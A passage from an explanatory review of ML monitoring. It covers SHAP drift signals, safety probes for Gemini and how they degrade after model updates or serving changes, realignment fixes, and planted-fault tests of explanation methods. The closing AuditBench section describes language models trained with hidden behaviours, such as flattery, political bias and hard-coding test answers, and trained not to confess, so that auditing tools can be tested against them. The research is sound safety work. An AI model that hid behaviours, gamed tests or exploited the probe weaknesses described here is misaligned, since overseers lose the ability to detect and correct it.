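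Duckworth and colleagues also suggest that if accuracy falls while the normalised SHAP scores stay the same, the relationship between features and outcomes has probably changed. This is a reasonable first guess and matches the third row of the table above, although weekly averages can hide offsetting changes among patients. A change in SHAP scores, however, does not rule out concept drift. Both kinds of drift may have happened at once in March 2020, and the researchers say they could not formally separate them.

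They also suggest that attributions could reveal a need for retraining before accuracy drops, but this has less support. In the first weeks of March, patients were already changing and the AUC had not yet dropped significantly. But this is a single event at one hospital, and the study set no threshold for an alert. The AUC also stayed stable in December, when respiratory rate had its first peak, so an alert sensitive enough to go off in March might have gone off then too. That alert would have been useful to a hospital watching for outbreaks, but a false alarm for a team deciding whether to retrain the model.

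Later research has not settled the question. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) points out that studies of tabular data have not examined whether an attribution alarm comes before the model fails, or how long before. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* notes that few studies have examined drift in models like Southampton's. The case for using attributions to diagnose drift may be stronger. *DriftGuard* (2026), on supply chain forecasts, reports that changes in SHAP values identified the causes of drift and guided repairs more effectively than errors alone.

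### Does a surrogate tree detect what SHAP rankings miss?

A study from September 2026 argues that SHAP can look reassuringly stable while a model deteriorates. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) propose a monitoring framework that combines four signals:

- a change in the top features by mean absolute SHAP value, which they compute with TreeSHAP, the fast version for tree-based models;
- a change in the top features of a surrogate decision tree;
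- a classifier that tries to tell old inputs from new ones;
- an estimate of the model's performance based on how confident its predictions are.

The framework calls for an audit if any one of the four crosses its threshold.

The researchers trained two kinds of tree-based model on several datasets and added two kinds of random noise to the test data. They also included one natural change, a household spending survey that ran through the start of the pandemic in 2020, for a total of 22 conditions. They compared the top five features before and after by measuring how much the two lists overlapped and how many features kept their rank.

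TreeSHAP's top five features often stayed the same when the surrogate's changed. For one model of household spending, the noise left TreeSHAP's list unchanged, but the two surrogate trees shared only two of their top five features. Zafar and colleagues conclude that stable SHAP attributions can give false reassurance, and that a global surrogate reveals changes that they miss.

Their own results give a different picture if one sorts the conditions by how much AUC the model lost:

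| Loss of AUC | Conditions | TreeSHAP's top five changed | Surrogate's top five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 point | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 to 5 points | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| More than 5 points | 5 | 3 | 4 |

(Here a list counts as changed if a feature dropped out of it. Two of the published figures are impossible for lists of five, an overlap of 55.56% and a rank agreement of 33%, so the exact numbers need some caution.)

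TreeSHAP's list never changed when the model lost less than a point of AUC, and it changed more often as the losses grew. The surrogate's list changed nearly every time, whether or not the model's performance had dropped. TreeSHAP missed some serious cases. In one, the AUC fell from 94.71% to 84.55% while its top five features stayed in the same order. So Zafar and colleagues are right that a stable SHAP ranking can't guarantee that a model still works. But a signal that almost always fires doesn't help a team decide when to act. The full framework raised an alert in all 22 conditions, including one in which the AUC was 75.70% both before and after the noise.

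The surrogate changed so often partly because the researchers trained a new tree on the drifted data. The model stayed the same, so the change in the tree came from the new inputs, the fitting process or both. Single decision trees are known to be unstable. When features are correlated, a small change in the data can change which of them the tree uses. At the invented bank, for example, a tree that split on income and one that split on loan size both reproduced the model perfectly. The researchers could have measured this instability by training a second tree on another sample without drift and comparing its top features with the first tree's. They did not run this control, and they acknowledge that they did not test how often the framework raises false alarms, which can lead a team to ignore real alarms.

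Their explanation for TreeSHAP's stability is also mistaken. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values directly from the structure of the trees, without fitting a local model. The method they describe, which randomly changes the data around one input and fits a simple model to the results, is LIME, another popular method for local explanations. The comparison was also not really between a local and a global explanation, because a ranking by mean absolute SHAP value over the whole test set is a global summary.

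The most worrying result in *FMMO* concerns COMPAS, a dataset of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The researchers added strong drift to age and race and measured the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model predicted would reoffend.

| Group | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.84% → 70.39% | 63.93% → 59.78% |
| Privileged | 10.17% → 36.17% | 67.98% → 63.63% |

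The gap between the groups grew by about 6.5 percentage points, and both groups became much worse off. Age was not among TreeSHAP's top five features before or after the drift, but it was in the surrogate's top five before the drift and dropped out afterwards. Zafar and colleagues warn that an auditor who relied on the stable SHAP ranking would have approved the model.

This warning is fair about the ranking, but the SHAP values must have changed. In the protected group, false positives nearly doubled while accuracy fell by only about 4 points. That is possible only if the model also correctly flagged many more of the people who reoffended, so it must have been flagging far more people overall. Since SHAP values add up to the output minus a fixed average, their distribution must have changed along with the outputs. A ranking of mean absolute values can hide such a change because it leaves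 out the direction of each effect.

The surrogate would not have revealed the harm either, because a feature dropping out of a tree does not show which group is worse off. Zafar and colleagues agree that neither explanation can show this directly, and they needed labels to compute the false positive rates. They describe group-specific performance estimates as part of the framework, but its published algorithm contains no check by group. Counting the share of each group that the model flags each week would have been much simpler, and would probably have caught the problem without labels or explanations.

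## Keeping probes accurate when a language model is updated

The monitors described so far check for changes in the data while the model stays the same. But developers fine-tune language models already in use, compress them to save money or replace them with new releases. A probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, may then give wrong answers even if users' prompts haven't changed.

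The simplest probe is linear. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, let $x_j$ be the activations at token $j$ in one chosen layer. The probe computes

$$s=b+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^\top x_j,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the prompt has some property, such as being harmful. To train the probe, developers label prompts with $\ell_i=1$ or $0$ and choose $w$ and $b$ to minimize the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_i[\ell_i\log p_i+(1-\ell_i)\log(1-p_i)]$.

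The weights $w$ define one direction in the activations, which is the same for every prompt. A step in that direction raises the log-odds by the same amount whether the prompt is a poem or a page of code. Using the probe therefore assumes that this direction means "harmful" across all inputs, which is a global claim, even though the probe scores inputs one at a time.

Developers still have to choose the threshold at which the probe's score raises an alarm. A common rule is to score benign prompts that were not used to train the probe and pick the lowest threshold that no more than 1% of them reach.

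### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google runs in its public Gemini products. A probe reuses activations that Gemini already computes, whereas checking every prompt with a second, equally capable language model might double the cost.

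They trained most of their probes on short prompts and some conversations with several turns, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They chose thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question.

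| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, peak of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
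| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts mainly because it averaged scores across all tokens. If a harmful request has 20 tokens that score +5 each and every other token scores −1, the average is +2 in a prompt of 40 tokens but almost exactly −1 in one of 900,000. Using the peak of a running average instead detects the request, so the probe's direction still carried the signal. But a long harmless prompt has many more chances to produce a high peak, so false alarms rose.

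The selected probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. It learns weights that favour the most informative tokens. An attention probe, which applies such weights across the whole prompt, worked about as well when trained on long prompts, but this took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

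The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model monitors. It was more accurate than the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had a weighted error of 3.71%, but a little less accurate than Flash. Kramár and colleagues also tested using the probe for clear cases and Flash for uncertain ones. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks in multi-turn conversations. All these figures come from prepared test sets, so they do not measure how well the probes work on live traffic.

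### Which updates harm a frozen probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then updated the models without changing the probes. Three types of probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information. A fourth, the refusal monitor, distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. For each model and type of probe, the study combined twelve updates, six layers and five training samples. Some compressed versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 combinations. In every combination, the probe had an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update.

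Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. The others used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Developers can keep these weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies the same method to a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
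|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization did little harm to the probes, but fine-tuning often damaged them. The exact percentages are less certain than the number of cells suggests, because the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight training runs, four per model, with the merged versions reusing the same added weights. Duan also calls QLoRA especially damaging, but the kind of training data may explain part of the difference between QLoRA and LoRA. The QLoRA runs used only safety training, while the LoRA figures average over safety, privacy and general training.

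The personal-information monitor was the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the refusal monitor. Duan suggests that details such as a phone number occupy directions that fine-tuning easily displaces, and some of the fine-tuning dealt with personal information directly. This monitor also started with a median AUC of 0.85, while the others started at about 0.95 or higher, so a smaller drop could take it below 0.70.

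Duan also tried to predict the damage before testing the updated model, using the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the old activations. The predictions ranked cells better than simple averages of past results, even for types of update missing from the training data (a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.58). For an unseen model they were barely better, at 0.67 against 0.64. The predictions can help a team decide which monitors to test first, but Duan rightly warns against using them instead of a test.

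### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

AUC measures only whether harmful prompts score above benign ones. Suppose benign scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold lets through 99% of benign prompts. If an update raises every score by 1, the AUC stays the same, but the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 9.2%. A service with a million benign prompts a day would go from 10,000 daily false alarms to 92,000.

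Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found in public models that a probe's threshold can stop working after an update even when its AUC barely changes. They set thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate and ran 18 tests on 16 updates. In the worst case, moving from the base model Mistral-7B to its chat version raised false alarms from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. With the next release of that chat model, false alarms almost disappeared, but the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC.

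The false alarm rate at least doubled in nine of the ten tests that started from a base model. In the eight tests between models that already followed instructions, it doubled in one and fell by more than half in another. Later updates to a chat model may therefore be safer than the first step from a base model, but the tests also differed in how they formatted prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that probe directions were almost identical across later training stages of the OLMo models, with a cosine of at least 0.998 (1 means the same direction). Their cosine with the base model's direction was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger.

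Duan's AUC criteria flagged none of the 18 tests. Shire and Kim also examined 156 combinations of update and layer, where those criteria caught 2% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had doubled or halved. Scoring the old benign prompts with the new model and counting alarms caught 94% of these cases and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. Choosing a new threshold from 1,000 such prompts brought the average false alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The new threshold did not always restore detection. After the Mistral chat update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts with it, compared with 40% before.

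Shire and Kim found a median AUC loss of about 0.009 after LoRA training, a quarter of what Duan found, and could not explain the gap. One possible reason is that Duan's probes used only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes that detect authorship transferred between base and chat models with little loss in performance when applied to the text itself, but with more loss where the model forms its answer. Nobody has yet tested whether this difference in token choice explains the gap.

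### Realigning the activations

Fine-tuning often moves information instead of destroying it. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Realignment tries to achieve the same without labels, by translating the new activations back into the old ones:

1. Collect unlabelled texts that are not in the test set.
2. Run each text $i$ through both models. Record the old activations $x_i$ and the new activations $x'_i$ at the probe's layer, and subtract each model's average.
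3. Find a matrix $A$ that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible. The orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections:

$$A=\arg\min_{A^\top A=I}\sum_i\|A x'_i-x_i\|^2=UV^\top,$$

where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $\sum_i x_i x_i'^\top$.

4. Apply the old probe to $Ax'$. Since $w^\top A x'=(A^\top w)^\top x'$, a developer can compute the new weights $A^\top w$ once and run the probe at no extra cost.
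5. Set a new threshold on benign prompts.

For example, suppose a model has two activations, the probe's weights are $w=(1,0)$, and an update turns every pair of activations $(a,b)$ into $(-b,a)$. A harmful prompt's activations move from $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$, so its score drops from 2 to 0. The rotation can be inferred from the unlabelled texts, so $A$ maps $(0,2)$ back to $(2,0)$ and the score returns to 2.

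Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. The averages are more convincing. The personal-information monitor originally averaged 0.855, and realignment returned it to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the gain came from matching the two models.

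Realignment did not reliably fix the threshold. Shire and Kim tried Procrustes and ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalizes large weights. The false alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their comparisons after ridge regression, and in 13 of them after Procrustes. A developer who realigns a probe therefore also needs to do the last step above.

### Moving a probe to a different model

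Alpman and Altun (2026) used a version of Procrustes that also works between models with different numbers of activations in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*. With only 600 unlabelled sentences, they moved probes between six models from four families. On three of their four main tasks, the probes kept between 94% and 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of probes trained directly on the new model. They kept 86% on the fourth task, which was judging whether statements are true. The probes that transferred best used a simple direction, the average activation for one label minus the average for the other.

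More flexible maps, including ridge, matched the activations on the 600 sentences more closely but transferred the probes worse. Ridge shrinks directions that vary little in ordinary text, and a probe may depend on those directions. This may also be why Shire and Kim's ridge maps left the false alarm rate so far off.

A flexible map can improve with more text. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used a variant of ridge regression on a model with 5,120 activations per layer, and the average AUC rose from 0.763 to 0.873 when the number of paired activations increased from about 5,000 to 76,000.

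Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its angular distances to several hundred fixed examples instead of fitting a map. A probe therefore receives the same number of features from any model. Their probes lost less accuracy than standard probes after LoRA and QLoRA updates. But when Alpman and Altun compared the two approaches using the same type of probe, the AUC was 0.11 higher with Procrustes.

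Transfer can also fail completely. When Bakker and Louizos transferred a probe to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to predict whether the model would solve a maths problem, its AUC was 0.52, close to guessing. A probe trained directly on that model reached about 0.79, so the model did contain the information. Alpman and Altun transferred a probe that predicts whether a model will change its answer to please the user. Its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the models changed their answers on different prompts. A rotation cannot correct this, because the probe's labels described the old model's behaviour.

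### Changes in the serving software

A probe's readings can change even when the model's weights do not, because servers process requests in batches and the batch size affects how the hardware rounds numbers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models, then varied the batch size and number format. For probes applied to the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual predictions changed.

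Probes that read the model's answer were less stable. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs, although accuracy differed by only 0.31 points because most changes cancelled out. Verdicts changed in 0.15% of cases where the two runs had produced the same tokens and in 12.9% where the tokens differed, because rounding had changed the text and the probe was reading a different answer. Khatri recommends comparing verdicts example by example, since overall accuracy can hide these changes. Safety monitors may be affected more than these probes because they have harder cases and must keep false alarms rare.

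The software can also pass the probe the wrong numbers. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free library that runs probes inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. For Llama-type models, vLLM returns a layer's activations in two parts, and a probe that reads only the first part gets entirely different values from those in its training data. The library adds the two parts together, and its release test checks that the sum matches a second program's result to within 0.1%. The library supports only one minor version of vLLM because it relies on undocumented internals, so a routine software upgrade is also a reason to check a probe.

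The library can pause the model while a probe runs, which lets the probe stop an answer, or run the probe alongside the model without delaying it. On a laptop, pausing the model for eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds. Khatri has not published timings for the graphics processors that most services use, where each step is much shorter.

### A routine for each update

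These results suggest that when a team first releases a probe, it should keep the labelled training texts, several thousand benign prompts from its own service, and a separate labelled test set that includes long prompts and multi-turn conversations. The benign prompts have to resemble real traffic. When Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on prompts from a different source, it wrongly flagged 31% of safe prompts that sound unsafe.

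After each change to the model or the serving software, the team can then:

1. Run a few fixed prompts through the live system and through a trusted offline copy of the same model, and confirm that the activations match.
2. Score the benign prompts at the old threshold and count the alarms. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the expected count is 10 and chance typically shifts it by about 3. With 5,000 prompts it is 50, give or take 7.
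3. Score the labelled test set, and record the AUC and the share of harmful prompts caught, separately for each kind of input.
4. Choose a repair from the table below. Set any new threshold on one half of the benign prompts and check it on the other half.
5. Repeat the tests, and read a sample of the prompts on which the old and new verdicts differ.

| Result | Repair |
|---|---|
| AUC steady, false alarms off target | Set a new threshold, then check detection again |
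| AUC or detection too low, training texts available | Retrain on the new model's activations and set a new threshold |
| AUC or detection too low, training texts lost or private | Realign, set a new threshold and test on labelled prompts |
| The labels describe the model's own behaviour | Label the new model's behaviour, then retrain |
| Still poor after retraining | Try other layers, and collect labels for the kinds of input that fail |

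Duan recommends trying realignment first and retraining only as a last resort. Alpman and Altun prefer retraining whenever the labelled texts still exist. Their approach seems better for probes that detect properties of the prompt, because the old labels remain valid and retraining requires only running those texts through the new model. Retraining may also improve the probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes for truth made fewer errors on chat-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, regardless of how many labels they were trained on.

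After quantization, a team seldom needs more than the first three steps. After fine-tuning or a new release, it should run them for every probe before deploying the new model, starting with the probes that performed worst after earlier updates.

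## Testing explanations on models with planted faults

Heatmaps exposed the horse classifier's reliance on a source tag, but one success doesn't show how many faults heatmaps miss or how often they would wrongly suggest a fault in a sound model. Researchers can measure both by creating the faults themselves. They train some models with a known defect and others without it, and confirm that the defect changed the first group's behaviour. Then they give the explanation tool to people or programs that don't know which models have the defect.

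Suppose a team trains 20 faulty and 20 clean models, and reviewers using a new tool flag 16 of the faulty ones and 6 of the clean ones. The detection rate is 16/20, or 80%, and the false alarm rate is 6/20, or 30%. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because reviewers who flagged every model would detect all the faults. False alarms matter most when faults are rare. If 10 of the next 100 models have the fault, the reviewers would flag about 8 of those and 27 of the 90 clean ones, so fewer than one in four flagged models would be faulty.

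The test also needs a comparison group of reviewers who don't have the tool. If they see only the models' predictions and flag 14 of the 20 faulty models and 2 of the 20 clean ones, the tool has raised detection from 70% to 80% and false alarms from 2 to 6. Chance would typically shift each count by one or two, so the gain in detection could be luck.

### Four kinds of fault in image classifiers

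In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted faults by whether they arise in the training data, the model's parameters or the inputs it receives after training. They planted four faults and tested 15 heatmap methods, mostly on a network trained to distinguish birds from dogs.

The first fault was a spurious correlation, with every bird placed in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then told empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. Each heatmap was scored by its similarity to an ideal heatmap that marks only the background, where 1 means identical and values close to 0 mean unrelated. When the ideal was based on the network's heatmap for the background alone, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. When the ideal marked the whole background evenly, 13 methods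 scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. The heatmaps did reflect the fault, but how well they appear to do so depends on the chosen ideal.

Wrong labels were harder to detect. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared heatmaps for the same picture from two networks, one trained with the picture's correct label and one with the wrong label. The similarity between the heatmaps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a heatmap would hardly help find mislabelled pictures.

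For the third fault, they reset a trained network's weights to random values one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Several methods, including guided backpropagation and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (the method behind the horse heatmaps), kept producing nearly the same heatmaps. A developer using one of these methods could therefore see a sensible heatmap even when the network is broken.

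The fourth fault was the wrong kind of input. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks that had learned to recognise other things, such as handwritten digits. The heatmaps often looked like those of a network trained on clothing, although for most methods the two networks' rankings of pixels by importance had almost nothing in common.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog breed classifiers. Participants saw pictures, predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of heatmap were 4, 4 and 3 for a clean model, and 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the second model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended the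 model anyway.

Participants firmly rejected models with the other three faults, mainly because they saw wrong breed names rather than because of the heatmaps. Checking the names works for dogs, which many people can recognise, but would work less well for a diagnosis that the tester can't verify. Since everyone saw heatmaps, the study cannot show how well people would have done without them.

### When the user does not know what to look for

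The heatmaps had an advantage in the background test because the researchers knew which cue they had planted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) removed that advantage in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag.

They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a slight blur of the background. For hands, where the network estimates how far the bones have developed, the cue marked children before puberty. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to the marked class $c$ and counted how many moved there:

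$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl(f(x^{+})=c\;\big|\;f(x)\neq c\bigr),$$

where $x^{+}$ is the image $x$ with the cue added. They called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85, and clean if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They compared three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution, here four kinds of heatmap.
- Concept activation. The user collects images that show a concept, such as a wrist or a tag, and trains a linear probe to find the concept's direction in the network's activations. The method measures how strongly a class's score responds to a step in that direction.
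- Training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most affect the network's loss on a chosen image.

For heatmaps, let $E_m(x)$ be the heatmap of model $m$ for image $x$, let $G$ be an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue, and let $S$ be the similarity measure from the earlier study. The three main metrics are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{known cue}&=S\bigl(E_{\text{faulty}}(x^{+}),\,G\bigr),\\
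\text{cause for concern}&=S\bigl(E_{\text{faulty}}(x),\,E_{\text{clean}}(x)\bigr),\\
\text{false alarm}&=S\bigl(E_{\text{clean}}(x^{+}),\,E_{\text{faulty}}(x^{+})\bigr).
\end{aligned}$$

The first should be high. The second covers a developer who happens to inspect only images without the cue. It should be low, because the developer could not tell the two networks apart if they produced the same heatmap. The third should also be low, because a clean network's heatmap should not look like that of a network that relies on the cue. The table gives the results for hands.

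| Metric | Tag, three gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue (high is good) | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern (low is good) | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

Guided backpropagation matched the known tag best, but it also produced similar heatmaps for faulty and clean networks. None of the methods marked the blur reliably. (An appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on blurred hands, so the size of this failure is uncertain.)

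The most worrying result for a developer is that the heatmaps gave false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues showed tagged images to clean networks, which ignored the tag. Every method's heatmaps still had a similarity of at least 0.41 to an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. With plain gradients on dog photographs, the clean network's heatmaps matched that ideal better than the faulty network's did (0.76 against 0.71). This may be because a tag has sharp edges, which such heatmaps tend to highlight.

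The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. By the researchers' rule of thumb, a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 is weak, so three of the four methods gave visibly different heatmaps for faulty and clean networks. But this difference does not reveal a tag that is absent from the image, and two clean networks trained separately might differ as much. The setting is also strict, because a developer with access to the training data could also inspect its many tagged images, or cluster their heatmaps as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

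Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the user tested for them by name. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of faulty and clean networks were statistically indistinguishable. Another method finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

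Training-point ranking worked if the user chose a tagged image, because the list then contained many other tagged images. A common quality check for such lists is the share of top-ranked images from the correct class. This share was higher when the network was faulty, so someone who relied on it would have trusted the faulty network more.

In a second user study, 200 people rated models on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues.

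| Participants saw | Clean model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Clean model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had concept scores and knew about the cues gave the faulty model a median rating below 3, the rating that means uncertainty. With heatmaps or concept scores, the faulty model's median was one point below the clean model's even among participants who had received no warning, while predictions alone produced no such drop. But a reviewer who is uncertain about a model may still release it.

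### Training an algorithm to stand in for the user

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so most compare only a few explanation methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose screening the methods first with an algorithm they call an agent:

1. Generate many models, some with the fault and some without. For each one, record exactly what a user would see, such as 100 data points with their predictions and explanations.
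2. Train the agent to tell from this material whether the model has the fault.
3. Test the agent on new models. Its accuracy estimates how much useful information the material contains.

They tried this with a fault from Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists: missing ages filled in with the average. To check the agent's results, they recruited 80 people through an online marketplace, 20 for each kind of material. Each person practised on 15 models with feedback, then judged 15 more. People saw plots of 1,000 data points for each model.

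| Material | Agent, 1 data point | Agent, 10 | Agent, 100 | Agent, 1,000 | People, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% | 84.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Additive model's curves | 64.8% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 55.2% | 56.9% | 64.5% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 57.5% | 57.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agent correctly predicted which materials would help people but greatly overestimated how much. People did significantly better with SHAP or the additive model than with LIME or predictions alone, and the other differences were not significant. With SHAP, the agent made no errors, while people were wrong about a third of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore advise using the agent to choose methods for a user study, not to replace the study.

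A SHAP explanation of a single data point was barely useful, while explanations of 100 data points nearly always revealed the fault. This is direct evidence that a developer looking for this kind of fault needs explanations across many inputs, since each explanation looks normal on its own.

The best method also depends on the question. In another test, the agent and 80 more people judged whether raising one feature would raise a model's output. With LIME, which had helped little with missing values, the agent was right 99.7% of the time and people 69.4%. With SHAP, the agent was right 64.9% of the time and people 41.4%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

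Both the agent and the people practised on labelled examples of the fault, so these figures measure how well they recognise a fault that someone has already described. The eleven data scientists in the original study had no such practice, and only four of them found the spike at 38 suspicious. Accuracy also combines missed faults and false alarms, which have very different consequences before a release.

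### Fifty-six language models with hidden behaviours

A language model's fault can appear only in certain conversations. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary answers. Others are rarer, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or passing the tests for impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers.

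Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. One version of this training used only answers that kept the secret. The other used a method called KTO and added confessions marked as bad answers, which made the models confess less often.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if a language model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 tool configurations, running each 16 times per model.

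Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its activations. Three of the black-box tools get unusual kinds of text from the target model. Text completion makes the model continue a plain document outside the chat format, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In the assisted version of each tool, another language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

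| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a separate auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the KTO models. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. The logit lens translates activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict.

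### Why useful evidence did not always help

Some tools had revealed the right evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons.

First, the investigator often left a tool unused or used it poorly. It never called the unassisted text completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway.

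Second, noisy tools distracted the investigator. A model steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults it did not have, and the investigator pursued these claims. With the Petri summaries, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it tested ideas taken from the summaries.

Third, the investigator could miss the meaning of good evidence. On a model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder showed items about the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check whether the solutions worked only on the tests.

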